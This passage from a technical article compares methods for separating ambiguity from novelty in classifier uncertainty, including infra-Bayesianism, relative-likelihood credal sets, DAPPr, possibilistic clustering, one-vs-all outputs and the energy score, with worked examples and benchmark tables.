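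Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. Its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the observed side would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it no longer has a reason to follow the better plan. To have one, it must also count the reward that the plan would have earned on tails. Since the agent would have said "tails" there, that reward contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

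| Answer after seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", ignoring the tails branch | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", ignoring the tails branch | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Heads", counting the tails branch | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", counting the tails branch | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Infra-Bayesianism therefore works with a set of pairs (m, b). The measure m assigns weights to possible histories, and these weights need not sum to one. The constant b is the expected reward from histories that the observations have already ruled out. The value of a plan is

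the smallest value of (expected reward under m) + b, over all pairs in the set.

After an observation, the agent removes the excluded histories from each m without rescaling it, and adds to b the reward those histories would have provided. The agent then rescales every pair in the same way, so the rescaling does not affect its choice. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the resulting objects, called infradistributions, as a generalization of credal sets.

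The total weight left in m shows how well that hypothesis predicted the observation, and is the same kind of quantity as p(x), which ordinary conditioning divides out. Suppose hypothesis A gave the observation a 50% chance and B gave it 1%, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent rescaled each measure to one, it would lose the information that A predicted the observation much better. If it left them unscaled but dropped the constants, B could contribute at most 0.01 and would usually be the worst case, so B would control the decision despite predicting worse. The constants correct this by including what the plan would have earned in the excluded histories. If that averages 0.9 under B and 0.5 under A, B's value lies between 0.891 and 0.901 and A's between 0.25 and 0.75, so A is the worst case and the agent's choice depends on it.

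Worst-case reasoning can make an agent too cautious, since a large enough set of hypotheses nearly always contains some disaster. If the disaster would happen whatever the agent did, the agent can mix that hypothesis with others by probability so that it doesn't affect the choice. Disasters that the agent could slightly reduce still make it too cautious. The main justification for worst-case reasoning is that it guarantees a minimum reward, which best-case reasoning would not.

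Infra-Bayesianism guides choice when the agent's models fail, but it does not detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the digit system earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for handing the image to a person. If the system can only place the probability of a "7" between 0.10 and 0.95, worst-case reasoning favors handing the image over, because answering "7" guarantees an expected score of only 0.10. For a clear "7" with a range from 0.90 to 0.95, it favors answering. The theory explains how to act on each range, but the builder needs another method to assign a wide range to an unfamiliar image such as the shoe.

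## Deriving possibility degrees from the models that fit the data

Comparing models that fit the training data about equally well can show whether the data determine the answer for a new input. Statisticians compare a model's fit with that of the best model using relative likelihood, which is the probability the model gives the training data divided by the probability the best model gives them. The best model scores 1, so relative likelihood is a possibility distribution over models, and it requires no prior probabilities for the models.

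### From relative likelihood to two degrees of uncertainty

Senge and colleagues use relative likelihood to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty when there are two classes, + and −. Let M(x) be the probability of + that model M gives for input x. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the relative likelihood of every allowed model.
2. Measure how strongly each model favors + by max(2M(x) − 1, 0). This is 0 for any probability up to one half and rises to 1 at certainty.
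3. For each model, take the smaller of these two numbers.
4. Take the largest result over all models. This is π(+), the degree to which + is plausible. Calculate π(−) in the same way, with 1 − M(x) in place of M(x).
5. Set epistemic uncertainty to the smaller of π(+) and π(−), and aleatoric uncertainty to one minus the larger.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to the formula

π(+) = sup min(relative likelihood of M, max(2M(x) − 1, 0)), over all allowed models M.

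A class is therefore plausible if at least one model both fits the data well and strongly favors that class. Epistemic uncertainty is high when both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when neither is. The difference between π(+) and π(−) measures how strongly the system favors the more plausible class.

In a coin-toss example, each model is a possible chance of heads, p. Before any toss, every value of p has a relative likelihood of 1, including p = 1 and p = 0, so heads and tails are both fully plausible. After five heads and five tails, the relative likelihood of p is (4p(1 − p))⁵. As p rises from 0.5, the relative likelihood falls and the preference for heads, 2p − 1, rises. They are equal, at about 0.41, when p ≈ 0.70.

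| Tosses so far | π(heads), π(tails) | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One head | 1, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One head, one tail | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Five of each | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Fifty of each | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

With balanced results, the uncertainty moves from epistemic to aleatoric as the tosses accumulate. Neither a single probability vector nor the evidential training loss achieves this. But epistemic uncertainty can rise with more data. It goes from 0.33 to 0.62 when a tail follows the first head, because the tail makes it much less clear which side the coin favors. The measure depends on whether plausible models differ on the favored side, and the number of observations affects it only by changing how they differ. When Senge and colleagues averaged over many simulated sequences of tosses, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily,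 but more slowly for coins closer to fair.

### The chest-pain study

Senge and colleagues tested the method on medical records, where a wrong answer can be serious and some kinds of patient are rare. The records covered 1,199 patients aged 35 or over who had told one of 74 general practitioners about chest pain. An expert panel reviewed six months of follow-up and decided that coronary heart disease was the cause in 135 cases. The system received five yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether the pain depended on exercise, so it could distinguish only 32 groups of patients.

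The researchers compared two families of models. In logistic regression, each fact multiplies the odds of heart disease by a fixed factor, whatever the other facts are. The second family, which they call a table classifier, estimates a separate probability for each of the 32 groups.

The new method classified about as well as the original models, with 92.1% correct for logistic regression and 91.5% for the table. Answering "no heart disease" for everyone would be right 88.7% of the time, only about three percentage points less. A more useful test is whether epistemic uncertainty is higher in smaller groups, as it should be. It was for the table, where its rank correlation with group size was −0.91, but for logistic regression the correlation was only −0.15.

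The doctors had also estimated each patient's probability of heart disease, and the researchers treated estimates near 0.5 as a sign of doubt. The system's uncertainty correlated with the doctors' doubt at just over 0.5 for logistic regression and 0.43 for the table. Accuracy also rose when the system left its most uncertain cases unclassified. Both tests used the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and each of the doctors' estimates was a single number. The tests therefore support the measure of total uncertainty but not its division into the two types.

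Two of the 32 groups contained only one patient each. Cross-validation tests each patient with models trained on other patients, so the models for these two were trained without any examples from their groups. The table classifier gave both patients an epistemic uncertainty of 0.999, and logistic regression gave them 0.0. Logistic regression classified both correctly, while the table classifier got one wrong. Logistic regression's assumption may therefore have been a good one here, though two patients are very little evidence.

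The table's uncertainty also falls quickly. A group of three leaves two patients for training, and if neither had heart disease, the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.17. A builder who flags only values above 0.5 would treat this group as familiar despite having only two patients to learn from.

### Why agreement between models can hide novelty

Logistic regression gives zeros for the same reason that the straight boundaries agree in Senge and colleagues' earlier example. When every well-fitting model favors one class, the other class has a plausibility of 0, so epistemic uncertainty is also 0. The formula does not include distance from the training data.

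Suppose the digit system measures only the length of the top bar. In the training data, every "1" has a bar shorter than 2 millimeters and every "7" has one longer than 4. Each allowed model is a cut-off that classifies anything shorter as a "1" and anything longer as a "7", with complete certainty. The system then receives the photograph of the shoe, and its measuring program wrongly records the sole as a bar 40 millimeters long. Every cut-off that fits the training data lies between 2 and 4 millimeters, so all of them classify the shoe as a "7". Both kinds of uncertainty are therefore 0, and the preference for "7" is at full strength.

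With the same training data, the result changes if the builder also allows models that call an image a "7" only when the bar length falls within a certain band. Some of these models fit the training data perfectly but have a band that ends below 40 millimeters, so they classify the shoe as a "1". Both digits then have a plausibility of 1, and epistemic uncertainty is also 1.

Senge and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are conditional on the model assumptions. This is a serious limitation for a system that has to detect novelty, because those assumptions are most likely to be wrong for inputs unlike the training data. More flexible models would help with the shoe, but too much flexibility makes familiar inputs look novel. The table classifier lets every group have any probability, so it reports ignorance about every group it has not seen, even one that differs from a large and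 well-known group in a single fact. A table of photographs would report ignorance about nearly all new photographs, because almost every one differs from all the training photographs in some pixel.

The method also needs a search over all allowed models for each new input. The search took about 1.5 seconds per patient with five facts, but a large neural network has millions of adjustable weights.

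### Credal sets from a likelihood threshold

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, adapt the idea to neural networks. They keep only the models whose relative likelihood is at or above a chosen threshold. These models' predictions for an input form its credal set, and a wider set means more epistemic uncertainty.

They illustrate the threshold with ten tosses of a fair coin, six of which land heads. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 keeps values from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 widens the range to about 0.49 to 0.70, which includes it. A lower threshold makes the set more likely to contain the true value but less informative.

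Nobody can list every network whose relative likelihood is above a threshold, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with 20. They first train one network as well as they can and treat it as the best model. They then give each of the others a target relative likelihood, spaced between the threshold and 1, and stop training it when it reaches that target. Networks trained in the usual way tend to make similar predictions, so the method also starts each one with a strong bias toward a different class. At the start, the predictions together span every possible probability vector, and the set shrinks as the networks learn. For each class, the final credal set runs from the lowest to the highest probability the networks give.

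With a large data set, the threshold can exclude networks that are only slightly worse than the best one, because the likelihood is a product over all training examples. If a network gives every correct label a probability 1% lower than the best network does, its relative likelihood over 50,000 examples is about 10⁻²¹⁸. A threshold of 0.2 on the full product allows the total loss to exceed the best network's by only about 1.6. The same threshold allows far worse networks if the software uses the average loss per example instead, so a builder has to know which quantity the code calculates.

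Löhr and colleagues tested whether the credal sets contained the distribution of labels that human annotators gave. This requires data with many labels per input, such as ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another. By changing the threshold, they could produce anything from narrow sets that often missed the annotators' distribution to wide sets that usually contained it. A rival method, which trains an ordinary ensemble and drops the outlying predictions, could produce only sets that usually missed it. The test is valuable because it covers ambiguity in familiar inputs, which most tests of unfamiliar images leave out.

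They also tested how well the credal sets detect novelty, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image's score was the highest entropy in its credal set minus the lowest. The table shows how often, in percent, an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.0 | 94.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 93.6 |
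| Threshold 0.4 | 73.9 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 58.2 | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary ensemble, same kind of credal set | 95.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 |

Detection was best at a threshold of 1.0, where every network is trained to fit the data as well as the best one. Lower thresholds admit networks that fit the training data less well. Their predictions therefore also differ on familiar images, which makes unfamiliar images stand out less. At 1.0, the method is close to an ordinary ensemble with unusual starting points and performs similarly.

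A low threshold gives credal sets that are more likely to contain the true proportions for an ambiguous input, but a high one gives a better novelty score, so no single threshold serves both purposes. A builder who needs both could train two sets of networks, or use a separate novelty check alongside the low threshold.

Other researchers train credal sets without relative likelihood. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2026) trains models for the worst case within a range of data distributions.

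### DAPPr: a single network in place of the search

Running an ensemble of 20 networks takes about 20 times as much computation as running one. DAPPr, short for Dirichlet-approximated possibilistic posterior predictions, is designed to produce the same kind of information with a single network. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) derives DAPPr's training loss from possibility theory.

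They build on *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025), which uses possibility only for what the learner does not know. In the coin example, the outcome of a toss has a probability because it is random, while each value for the coin's chance of heads has a possibility because that chance is fixed but unknown. Hieu and colleagues show that combining probability and possibility in this way keeps many convenient features of Bayesian inference. For example, the possibility function stays in the same mathematical family when it is updated on new tosses.

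The derivation of DAPPr starts from the relative likelihood of every setting θ of a network's weights. If L(θ) is the total cross-entropy loss on the training data, the possibility of θ is

π(θ) = exp(−L(θ)) / sup exp(−L(θ′)), with the supremum over all settings θ′.

The next step moves from weights to predictions. For an input x, the possibility of a probability vector p is the largest possibility of any setting that produces p:

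g*(p) = sup π(θ), over all θ for which the network's output for x is p.

If a network that fits the data well predicts the probability vector (0.9, 0.1) for an image, that vector is a plausible prediction, even if most other networks predict something different. The method of Senge and colleagues reduces this information to one degree per class, while g* assigns a possibility to every probability vector. Calculating g* exactly would again require a search over all settings of the weights.

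Ni and colleagues avoid the search with an assumption about large networks. They assume that such a network can give any prediction for one training example with almost no effect on its loss for all the others. The other examples then place no constraint on p, and only the example's own label matters. For a training image labeled "1",

g*(p) is approximately p₁, the probability that p gives to "1".

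This is the same function as for a coin after a single head.

Ni and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They trained an already trained network a little further while forcing it to give one image a random probability vector. The total loss on the other images, about 320, changed by about 0.25, which they call negligible. But a model's possibility depends on the change itself, not its share of the total, and an increase of 0.25 multiplies the possibility by about 0.78. For comparison, lowering the probability of the correct label from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by 0.5. The approximation is therefore reasonable but rougher than the comparison with 320 suggests.

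### The Dirichlet possibility function and the training loss

The network outputs one positive number per option, α₁ to α_K, with a total of α₀. These define a Dirichlet possibility function, which gives each probability vector p the possibility

α₀^α₀ × (p₁/α₁)^α₁ × … × (p_K/α_K)^α_K.

The largest value is 1, at p = (α₁/α₀, …, α_K/α₀). For a coin, the parameters are the numbers of heads and tails. Parameters of (5, 5) give (4p(1 − p))⁵, the relative likelihood of p after five heads and five tails. Parameters of (0, 0) give every p a possibility of 1, which represents total ignorance. Parameters of (1, 1) represent one head and one tail here, although they represent ignorance in an ordinary Dirichlet distribution.

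Training compares the network's function with the target p_y, where y is the correct option. It looks for the probability vector whose possibility the network overstates most, as a ratio, and lowers the possibility there. Ni and colleagues derive a formula for this vector. Its entry for each option is

(α_k − y_k) / (α₀ − 1),

where y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Suppose the parameters are (3, 2) and the label is "1". The network's preferred prediction is (0.6, 0.4), but the vector it overstates most is (0.5, 0.5). It gives this vector a possibility of 0.90, while the target is 0.5. The next training step lowers the 0.90.

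Lowering overstated values does not stop the function from becoming too narrow. A function that allows only near-certainty in the correct label never exceeds the target by much, so training could push the evidence up without limit. Ni and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to a small weight λ times the sum of the squared parameters for the wrong labels. They base it on a principle of possibility theory that a learner should commit to no more than the evidence supports. The penalty limits only the evidence for wrong labels, so the evidence for the correct label can still grow.

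After training, the system reads two numbers from the parameters:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 − max α_k/α₀, one minus the probability of the preferred option.
- Epistemic uncertainty is K/α₀, the same formula as vacuity in evidential deep learning.

The aleatoric number is 0.5 for both (20, 20), which would suit the ambiguous stroke, and (1.1, 1.1), which would suit the shoe. It therefore indicates ambiguity only when the epistemic number is low.

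The formula for the overstated vector requires every parameter to exceed 1, and the network's last layer guarantees this. DAPPr therefore cannot express total ignorance. The least informed output it can approach, (1, 1), has an epistemic uncertainty of 1, but its possibility function still assigns (0.9, 0.1) a possibility of only 0.36, lower than that of (0.5, 0.5).

### Results on images and on a language model

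Ni and colleagues compared DAPPr with evidential deep learning (EDL), several of its successors and other methods. Their main score, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale up to 100. To calculate it, they accept inputs in order of increasing epistemic uncertainty and track what share of the accepted inputs is familiar. Random guessing gets an AUPR equal to the share of test images that are familiar, so its score depends on the mix of images, which is not true of the percentages for Löhr and colleagues.

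The table gives the AUPR for two training collections, each paired with two sets of unfamiliar images. F-EDL is a later version of EDL that uses a more flexible family of distributions.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | DAPPr | F-EDL | Random-set network | EDL | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 91.72 | 91.20 | 89.68 | 79.12 | 86.90 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 88.37 | 88.94 | 84.18 | 89.92 |
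| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 73.32 | 75.35 | 73.51 | 56.21 | 75.09 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 79.11 | 80.58 | 78.08 | 70.13 | 80.02 |

DAPPr did much better than the original EDL and about as well as F-EDL. It led F-EDL by 0.52 points on house numbers with CIFAR-10 and trailed it by 2.03 with CIFAR-100. Each method's results varied between training runs by more than one point in the first case and more than two in the second, so neither gap is good evidence that one method is better. Ni and colleagues also took the EDL and F-EDL figures from an earlier paper instead of training those networks themselves.

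The advantage was larger on collections with many similar classes. On CUB, which contains 200 species of bird, DAPPr classified 56.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 47.2% for ordinary cross-entropy training. With scene photographs as the unfamiliar images, DAPPr's AUPR was 59.39, compared with 36.69 for cross-entropy. Random guessing would score about 14, because the test had many more scenes than birds. The next best method was R-EDL, another successor to EDL, with 55.74. Averaged over three sets of unfamiliar images, DAPPr's AUPR was 72.23 and R-EDL's was 70.98.

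DAPPr also adds little computing time. One training pass through a collection of dog photographs took 37 seconds, compared with 36 for cross-entropy training, and the two methods took equally long to make predictions.

In another experiment, Ni and colleagues varied the amount of CIFAR-100 training data. DAPPr's average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the data grew, while EDL's rose at some points. Epistemic uncertainty should fall steadily with more training data, but an average over all test images does not show whether the network distinguishes ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones.

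They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They then measured how often its epistemic uncertainty was higher for a question from another test than for one from OpenBookQA.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPPr | 89.5 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| IB-EDL, an evidential method for language models | 88.7 | 88.6 | 94.3 | 83.9 |
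| Original EDL | 87.2 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.1 | 60.4 | 53.3 | 63.7 |

These are large improvements over ordinary fine-tuning, and on CommonsenseQA DAPPr also clearly beat its closest rival. But the scores measure whether the system can tell which test a question comes from. The model may be able to answer an ARC-Easy question even if its wording differs from that of the OpenBookQA questions. A system that refused all such questions would score well here but be unnecessarily cautious in use.

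### How much of the gain comes from possibility theory

Ni and colleagues attribute the improvement to their possibilistic derivation, but the added penalty seems to matter at least as much in their experiments. When they removed it, the average AUPR on CUB fell from 72.23 to 53.73. Ordinary cross-entropy training, with entropy as the novelty score, averages 62.35 on the same three sets. The derived loss without the penalty therefore detected novelty less well than the method it was meant to replace, though it classified slightly more birds correctly. On the dog photographs, removing the penalty lowered the average from 85.53 to 72.95, again below cross-entropy, which scores 80.92.

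The algebra helps explain this. Substituting the formula for the overstated vector back into the objective makes all the separate terms for the wrong options cancel. The objective is then

φ(α₀) − φ(α_y), where φ(a) = a ln a − (a − 1) ln(a − 1)

and α_y is the parameter for the correct option. For large a, φ(a) is close to ln a + 1, so the objective is close to −ln(α_y/α₀). This is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the preferred prediction. With parameters of (20, 2) and the label "1", the derived loss is 0.098 and cross-entropy is 0.095. Much of the theory therefore leads back to a loss that nearly everyone already uses.

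Adding the penalty to EDL reduced accuracy to about 1% on the bird and dog collections, and Ni and colleagues argue from this that the penalty works only within their framework. On CIFAR-100, however, EDL with the penalty reached 42.3%, close to the 45.9% they list for EDL alone. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, it reached 56.1%, compared with 42.6% for EDL alone. Their comparisons do not isolate the contribution of the theory. An experiment that did so would apply cross-entropy to α_y/α₀ with the same last layer, penalty and K/α₀ score. If this did as well as DAPPr, the gain would come from the penalty and the way the network expresses its output.

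The simplified target also discards the evidence that relative likelihood normally combines across observations. In the coin example, epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.41 after ten balanced tosses to 0.18 after a hundred, because the likelihood combines all the tosses. DAPPr's target uses the label of only one training example at a time. Ni and colleagues note that if the same input occurs twice with different labels, the target should combine both, but they call this case rare. Exact copies are rare among photographs, but near-copies, such as many similar strokes, are common, and the loss treats each one separately.

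DAPPr therefore shares a weakness of EDL, though in a milder form. If half of a set of similar strokes is labeled "1" and the other half "7", the average loss is lowest at about (4.3, 4.3) with the penalty weight that Ni and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. This gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.23, compared with 0.89 for EDL at full penalty. DAPPr's value is the same for ten strokes as for ten thousand, but it could approach 0 if all the strokes had the same label, so ambiguity raises a number meant to measure lack of knowledge. A real network will not reach these values exactly, but a threshold low enough to catch mildly unfamiliar inputs could also flag familiar ambiguous ones.

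Other methods have a similar problem. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites evidence that, across many methods, estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty share most of their variance, so the two tend to rise and fall together.

The high-capacity assumption raises a more basic difficulty for novelty. If a large network can give one image any prediction without affecting its loss on the others, it should be able to do the same for an image it has never seen. A new image has no label in the training data, so nothing constrains its prediction. The exact target g* would then give every probability vector a possibility of 1, for a clean new "1" as well as for the shoe. The table classifier had the same problem, since every new image was an empty row.

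DAPPr nevertheless gives familiar test images much more evidence than unfamiliar ones, probably because of how the trained network generalizes. The network learns to output high evidence for its training images, and this carries over more to new images with similar internal features than to images with different ones. How similar the images must be depends on the architecture, the training process and the penalty; possibility theory, as DAPPr uses it, does not specify this. A builder can find out how well the network separates familiar from unfamiliar images only by testing it on inputs like those it will receive in use.

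## Scoring how well an input fits each option

A more direct way to separate the stroke from the shoe is to score how well the input fits each option independently, so that a high score for one option does not lower the others. Two high scores then mean ambiguity, and two low scores mean novelty. The fit scores in the digit example were made up to behave this way. Real systems have to learn such scores, and the training used in several common methods reintroduces the sum-to-one rule.

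### Possibilistic clustering

The idea is older than modern neural networks. Clustering programs sort unlabeled data points into groups, usually by finding a center for each group. In fuzzy c-means, a standard method, every point has a degree of membership in every cluster. The program looks for the centers and memberships that minimize

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵐ dᵢⱼ², with Σᵢ uᵢⱼ = 1 for every point j.

Here uᵢⱼ is the membership of point j in cluster i, dᵢⱼ is its distance from the cluster's center, and m is a number above 1 that controls how gradual the memberships are. Because each point's memberships must sum to one, only its relative distances from the centers matter. A point halfway between two centers gets (0.5, 0.5), and so does an outlier equally far from both, however far away it is.

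Krishnapuram and Keller (1993) removed the constraint and interpreted the memberships as degrees of possibility. Removing it is not enough, because the sum is then lowest when every membership is zero. Keller and Krishnapuram, in *Possibilistic Clustering for Shape Recognition*, give an objective with a second term that rewards high memberships:

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵐ dᵢⱼ² + Σᵢ ηᵢ Σⱼ (1 − uᵢⱼ)ᵐ.

The best membership for given centers is then

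uᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + (dᵢⱼ²/ηᵢ)^(1/(m − 1))),

which depends on the distance to one center only. The width ηᵢ is the squared distance at which membership falls to 0.5. The table shows the results for centers at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with m = 2 and both widths set to 6.

| Point | Squared distances | Memberships that sum to one | Possibilistic memberships |
|---|---|---|---|
| First center, (−2, 0) | 0 and 16 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.27) |
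| Midpoint, (0, 0) | 4 and 4 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.60) |
| Outlier, (0, 20) | 404 and 404 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.01, 0.01) |

Although Krishnapuram and Keller call these numbers possibilities, they follow the fit-score convention, in which two low values mean that nothing matches.

The separation depends on the widths. The midpoint's memberships fall to 0.13 with widths of 0.6, and the outlier's rise to 0.13 with widths of 60. Keller and Krishnapuram recommend setting each width to the cluster's average squared distance, weighted by membership, and report that changing the widths by a factor of ten hardly affected the final clustering. Even if the cluster positions hardly change, the memberships change a great deal. *A Novel Adaptive Possibilistic Clustering Algorithm* (2014) disputes that even the positions are so stable, warning that the method needs good estimates of the widths, especially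 on demanding data.

MathWorks' *Cluster Data Using Possibilistic FCM Clustering* gives an example with 100 points, three clusters and several outliers. When each point's memberships had to sum to one, the outliers had memberships of about 0.4 to 0.8 and shifted two of the cluster centers by about a quarter of a unit. The centers are roughly 6 to 8 units apart, so the constraint distorted the memberships far more than the clusters. Without the constraint, the outliers' memberships were much lower. The example then flags any point whose largest membership is below 0.2, a threshold that MathWorks calls somewhat arbitrary.

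However, the possibilistic version put all three clusters in essentially the same place when given a random start. The objective splits into a separate problem for each cluster, so two clusters can settle on the same dense group of points. Every point in that group would then have several high memberships and look ambiguous. MathWorks avoids this by starting from the ordinary fuzzy result. A builder with labeled data can avoid it altogether by calculating each option's center from that option's examples.

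Masulli and Rovetta (2005), in *Soft Transition from Probabilistic to Possibilistic Fuzzy Clustering*, show that entropy-based methods compute both probabilistic and possibilistic memberships from exp(−dᵢⱼ/β), where β sets the scale. The possibilistic memberships are these values themselves. Dividing the values by their sum over the clusters gives the probabilistic memberships, which sum to one. This division makes them a softmax with −dᵢⱼ/β as the logits.

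They also define a range of compromises, controlled by a parameter α that runs from 1 (the full constraint) towards 0 (no constraint). With α at 0.5, starting values of (0.80, 0.80) become (0.71, 0.71), and (0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.25, 0.25). A partial constraint therefore still distinguishes the stroke from the shoe, but less clearly.

### One yes-or-no output per option

A neural network can score options separately by applying a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z instead of applying a softmax to all the logits together. Logits of (1.4, 1.4) then give scores of (0.80, 0.80), and (−2.9, −2.9) gives (0.05, 0.05). Each output estimates whether the input belongs to one class rather than any other, so people call the method one-vs-all or one-against-the-rest. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) recommends considering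 this method for unfamiliar inputs because all the outputs can be low at once.

The usual loss for an image with correct class y is

−ln p_y − Σ ln(1 − p_k), summed over every other class k.

Adding a constant to all the logits changes this loss, so training does fix their overall level. But the best outputs for a familiar input are the label proportions, which still sum to one. Suppose the training data contain many similar strokes, half labeled "1" and half labeled "7". The loss for each of these two outputs is lowest at 0.5, the share of the strokes with that label. To learn a pair of scores such as (0.80, 0.80), the model would need different labels, for example from annotators who mark every digit that a stroke could be.

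For a system trained on single labels, the sum of the outputs is a better novelty signal than the largest output, because the sum should be near one for any familiar input. The largest output falls to a half when two classes fit a familiar input equally well, and to a third when three do.

With only two options, even the sum of the scores carries no information. Training "1 or not" and "7 or not" on the same images is the same problem with the labels swapped, since every "not 1" is a "7". The best last layer for given features has opposite weights for the two outputs, so they sum to one for every input, including the shoe. With all ten digits, the network can learn to give low scores to all of them at once. Whether it does this for a shoe depends on how it generalizes, because its only negative examples for each digit are the other nine digits.

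*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) compared separate sigmoids with softmax. It also tested both with distance-based logits, where each logit is minus the distance between the image's internal features and a learned class center. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the networks correctly distinguished a familiar image from an unfamiliar one.

| Output | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 and house numbers |
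|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.3 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 64.2 |
| Separate sigmoids | 84.5 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| Distances with softmax | 74.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Distances with separate sigmoids | 68.1 | 61.9 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Separate sigmoids helped a lot with ten classes and very little with a hundred. Part of the gain with ten classes came from a weak baseline. Manchingal and colleagues later reported 93.1% for an ordinary softmax network on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, higher than the sigmoids scored here.

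### Distance to each class

Distances should suit novelty detection, but how a system combines them matters. Suppose one image is at distance 1 from each of two class centers and another is at distance 5 from each. Softmax gives both images (0.5, 0.5), so the common distance cancels just as a common constant does. Padhy and colleagues use a separate score for each class instead,

2 / (1 + exp(distance)),

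which is 1 at the center of the class. (Their printed formula has a minus sign before the distance, which must be a slip, because the score would then rise with distance.) The two images get (0.54, 0.54) and (0.01, 0.01).

This is the pattern a builder wants, but the distance-based sigmoids did worst in the table. Padhy and colleagues found that the network also gave low scores to familiar images that it misclassified, so their scores overlapped with those of unfamiliar images. The overlap is harmless if a system only has to avoid mistakes, since it should reject both kinds of image, but it is a problem if the system has to tell them apart. Training was also difficult with many classes. On ImageNet, the distance-based version was less accurate than softmax, and Padhy and colleagues suspect that each training batch held too few examples of some classes to place their centers well.

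Another design choice loses the distinction between ambiguity and novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) scores an input by its distance to the nearest class minus its average distance to the remaining classes. Distances are measured to nearby training examples in logit space. The paper presents the score's penalty on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs as an advantage. With two classes, however, a clean "1" at distances 1 and 9 scores −8, while an ambiguous stroke at 3 and 3 and a shoe at 30 and 30 both score 0. The subtraction may improve a detector that only has to reject doubtful inputs, but a builder who wants to separate ambiguity from novelty should store the two distances themselves.

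Distances also depend on the features. If feature collapse gives the shoe nearly the same features as a "7", it will be close to the center for "7", and no scoring formula can correct this.

### The energy score

The energy score promises a novelty signal from a softmax network that someone has already trained. It uses the quantity

F(x) = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

known as the log-sum-exp of the logits. The energy is −F(x), so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high F. Logits of (10, 10) give an F of about 10.7 and (0, 0) gives about 0.7, although softmax turns both into (0.5, 0.5). F is the logarithm of the number that softmax divides by, so storing it is the same as storing the sum of the fit scores before rescaling. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, credits the method to Liu and colleagues (2020). Some versions divide the logits by a temperature before taking exponentials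 and multiply the result by the temperature afterwards.

*Face-trace* (2026) uses the score in a system that identifies which program generated a synthetic face. It sets the threshold using only faces from known generators, so that 5% of them are rejected. This fixes the false alarm rate but does not determine how many faces from unknown generators the system will catch. *Face-trace* attributes the low energy of faces from known generators to the classifier's greater confidence in them. Ambiguity also lowers confidence, so a face that two known generators could have made may have high energy too.

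F is useful only if the constant that softmax removes has some meaning. The cross-entropy loss does not depend on that constant, so its gradient with respect to the logits sums to zero across the options.

As a result, under plain gradient descent, the average of the options' weight vectors in the last layer stays at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pulls that average towards zero, so the average logit can end up nearly the same for every input. Optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately follow this pattern only roughly.

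If it does, the energy score contains nothing new. Since ln p_k = z_k − F for every option, averaging over the options gives

F = (average logit) − (average of ln p_k).

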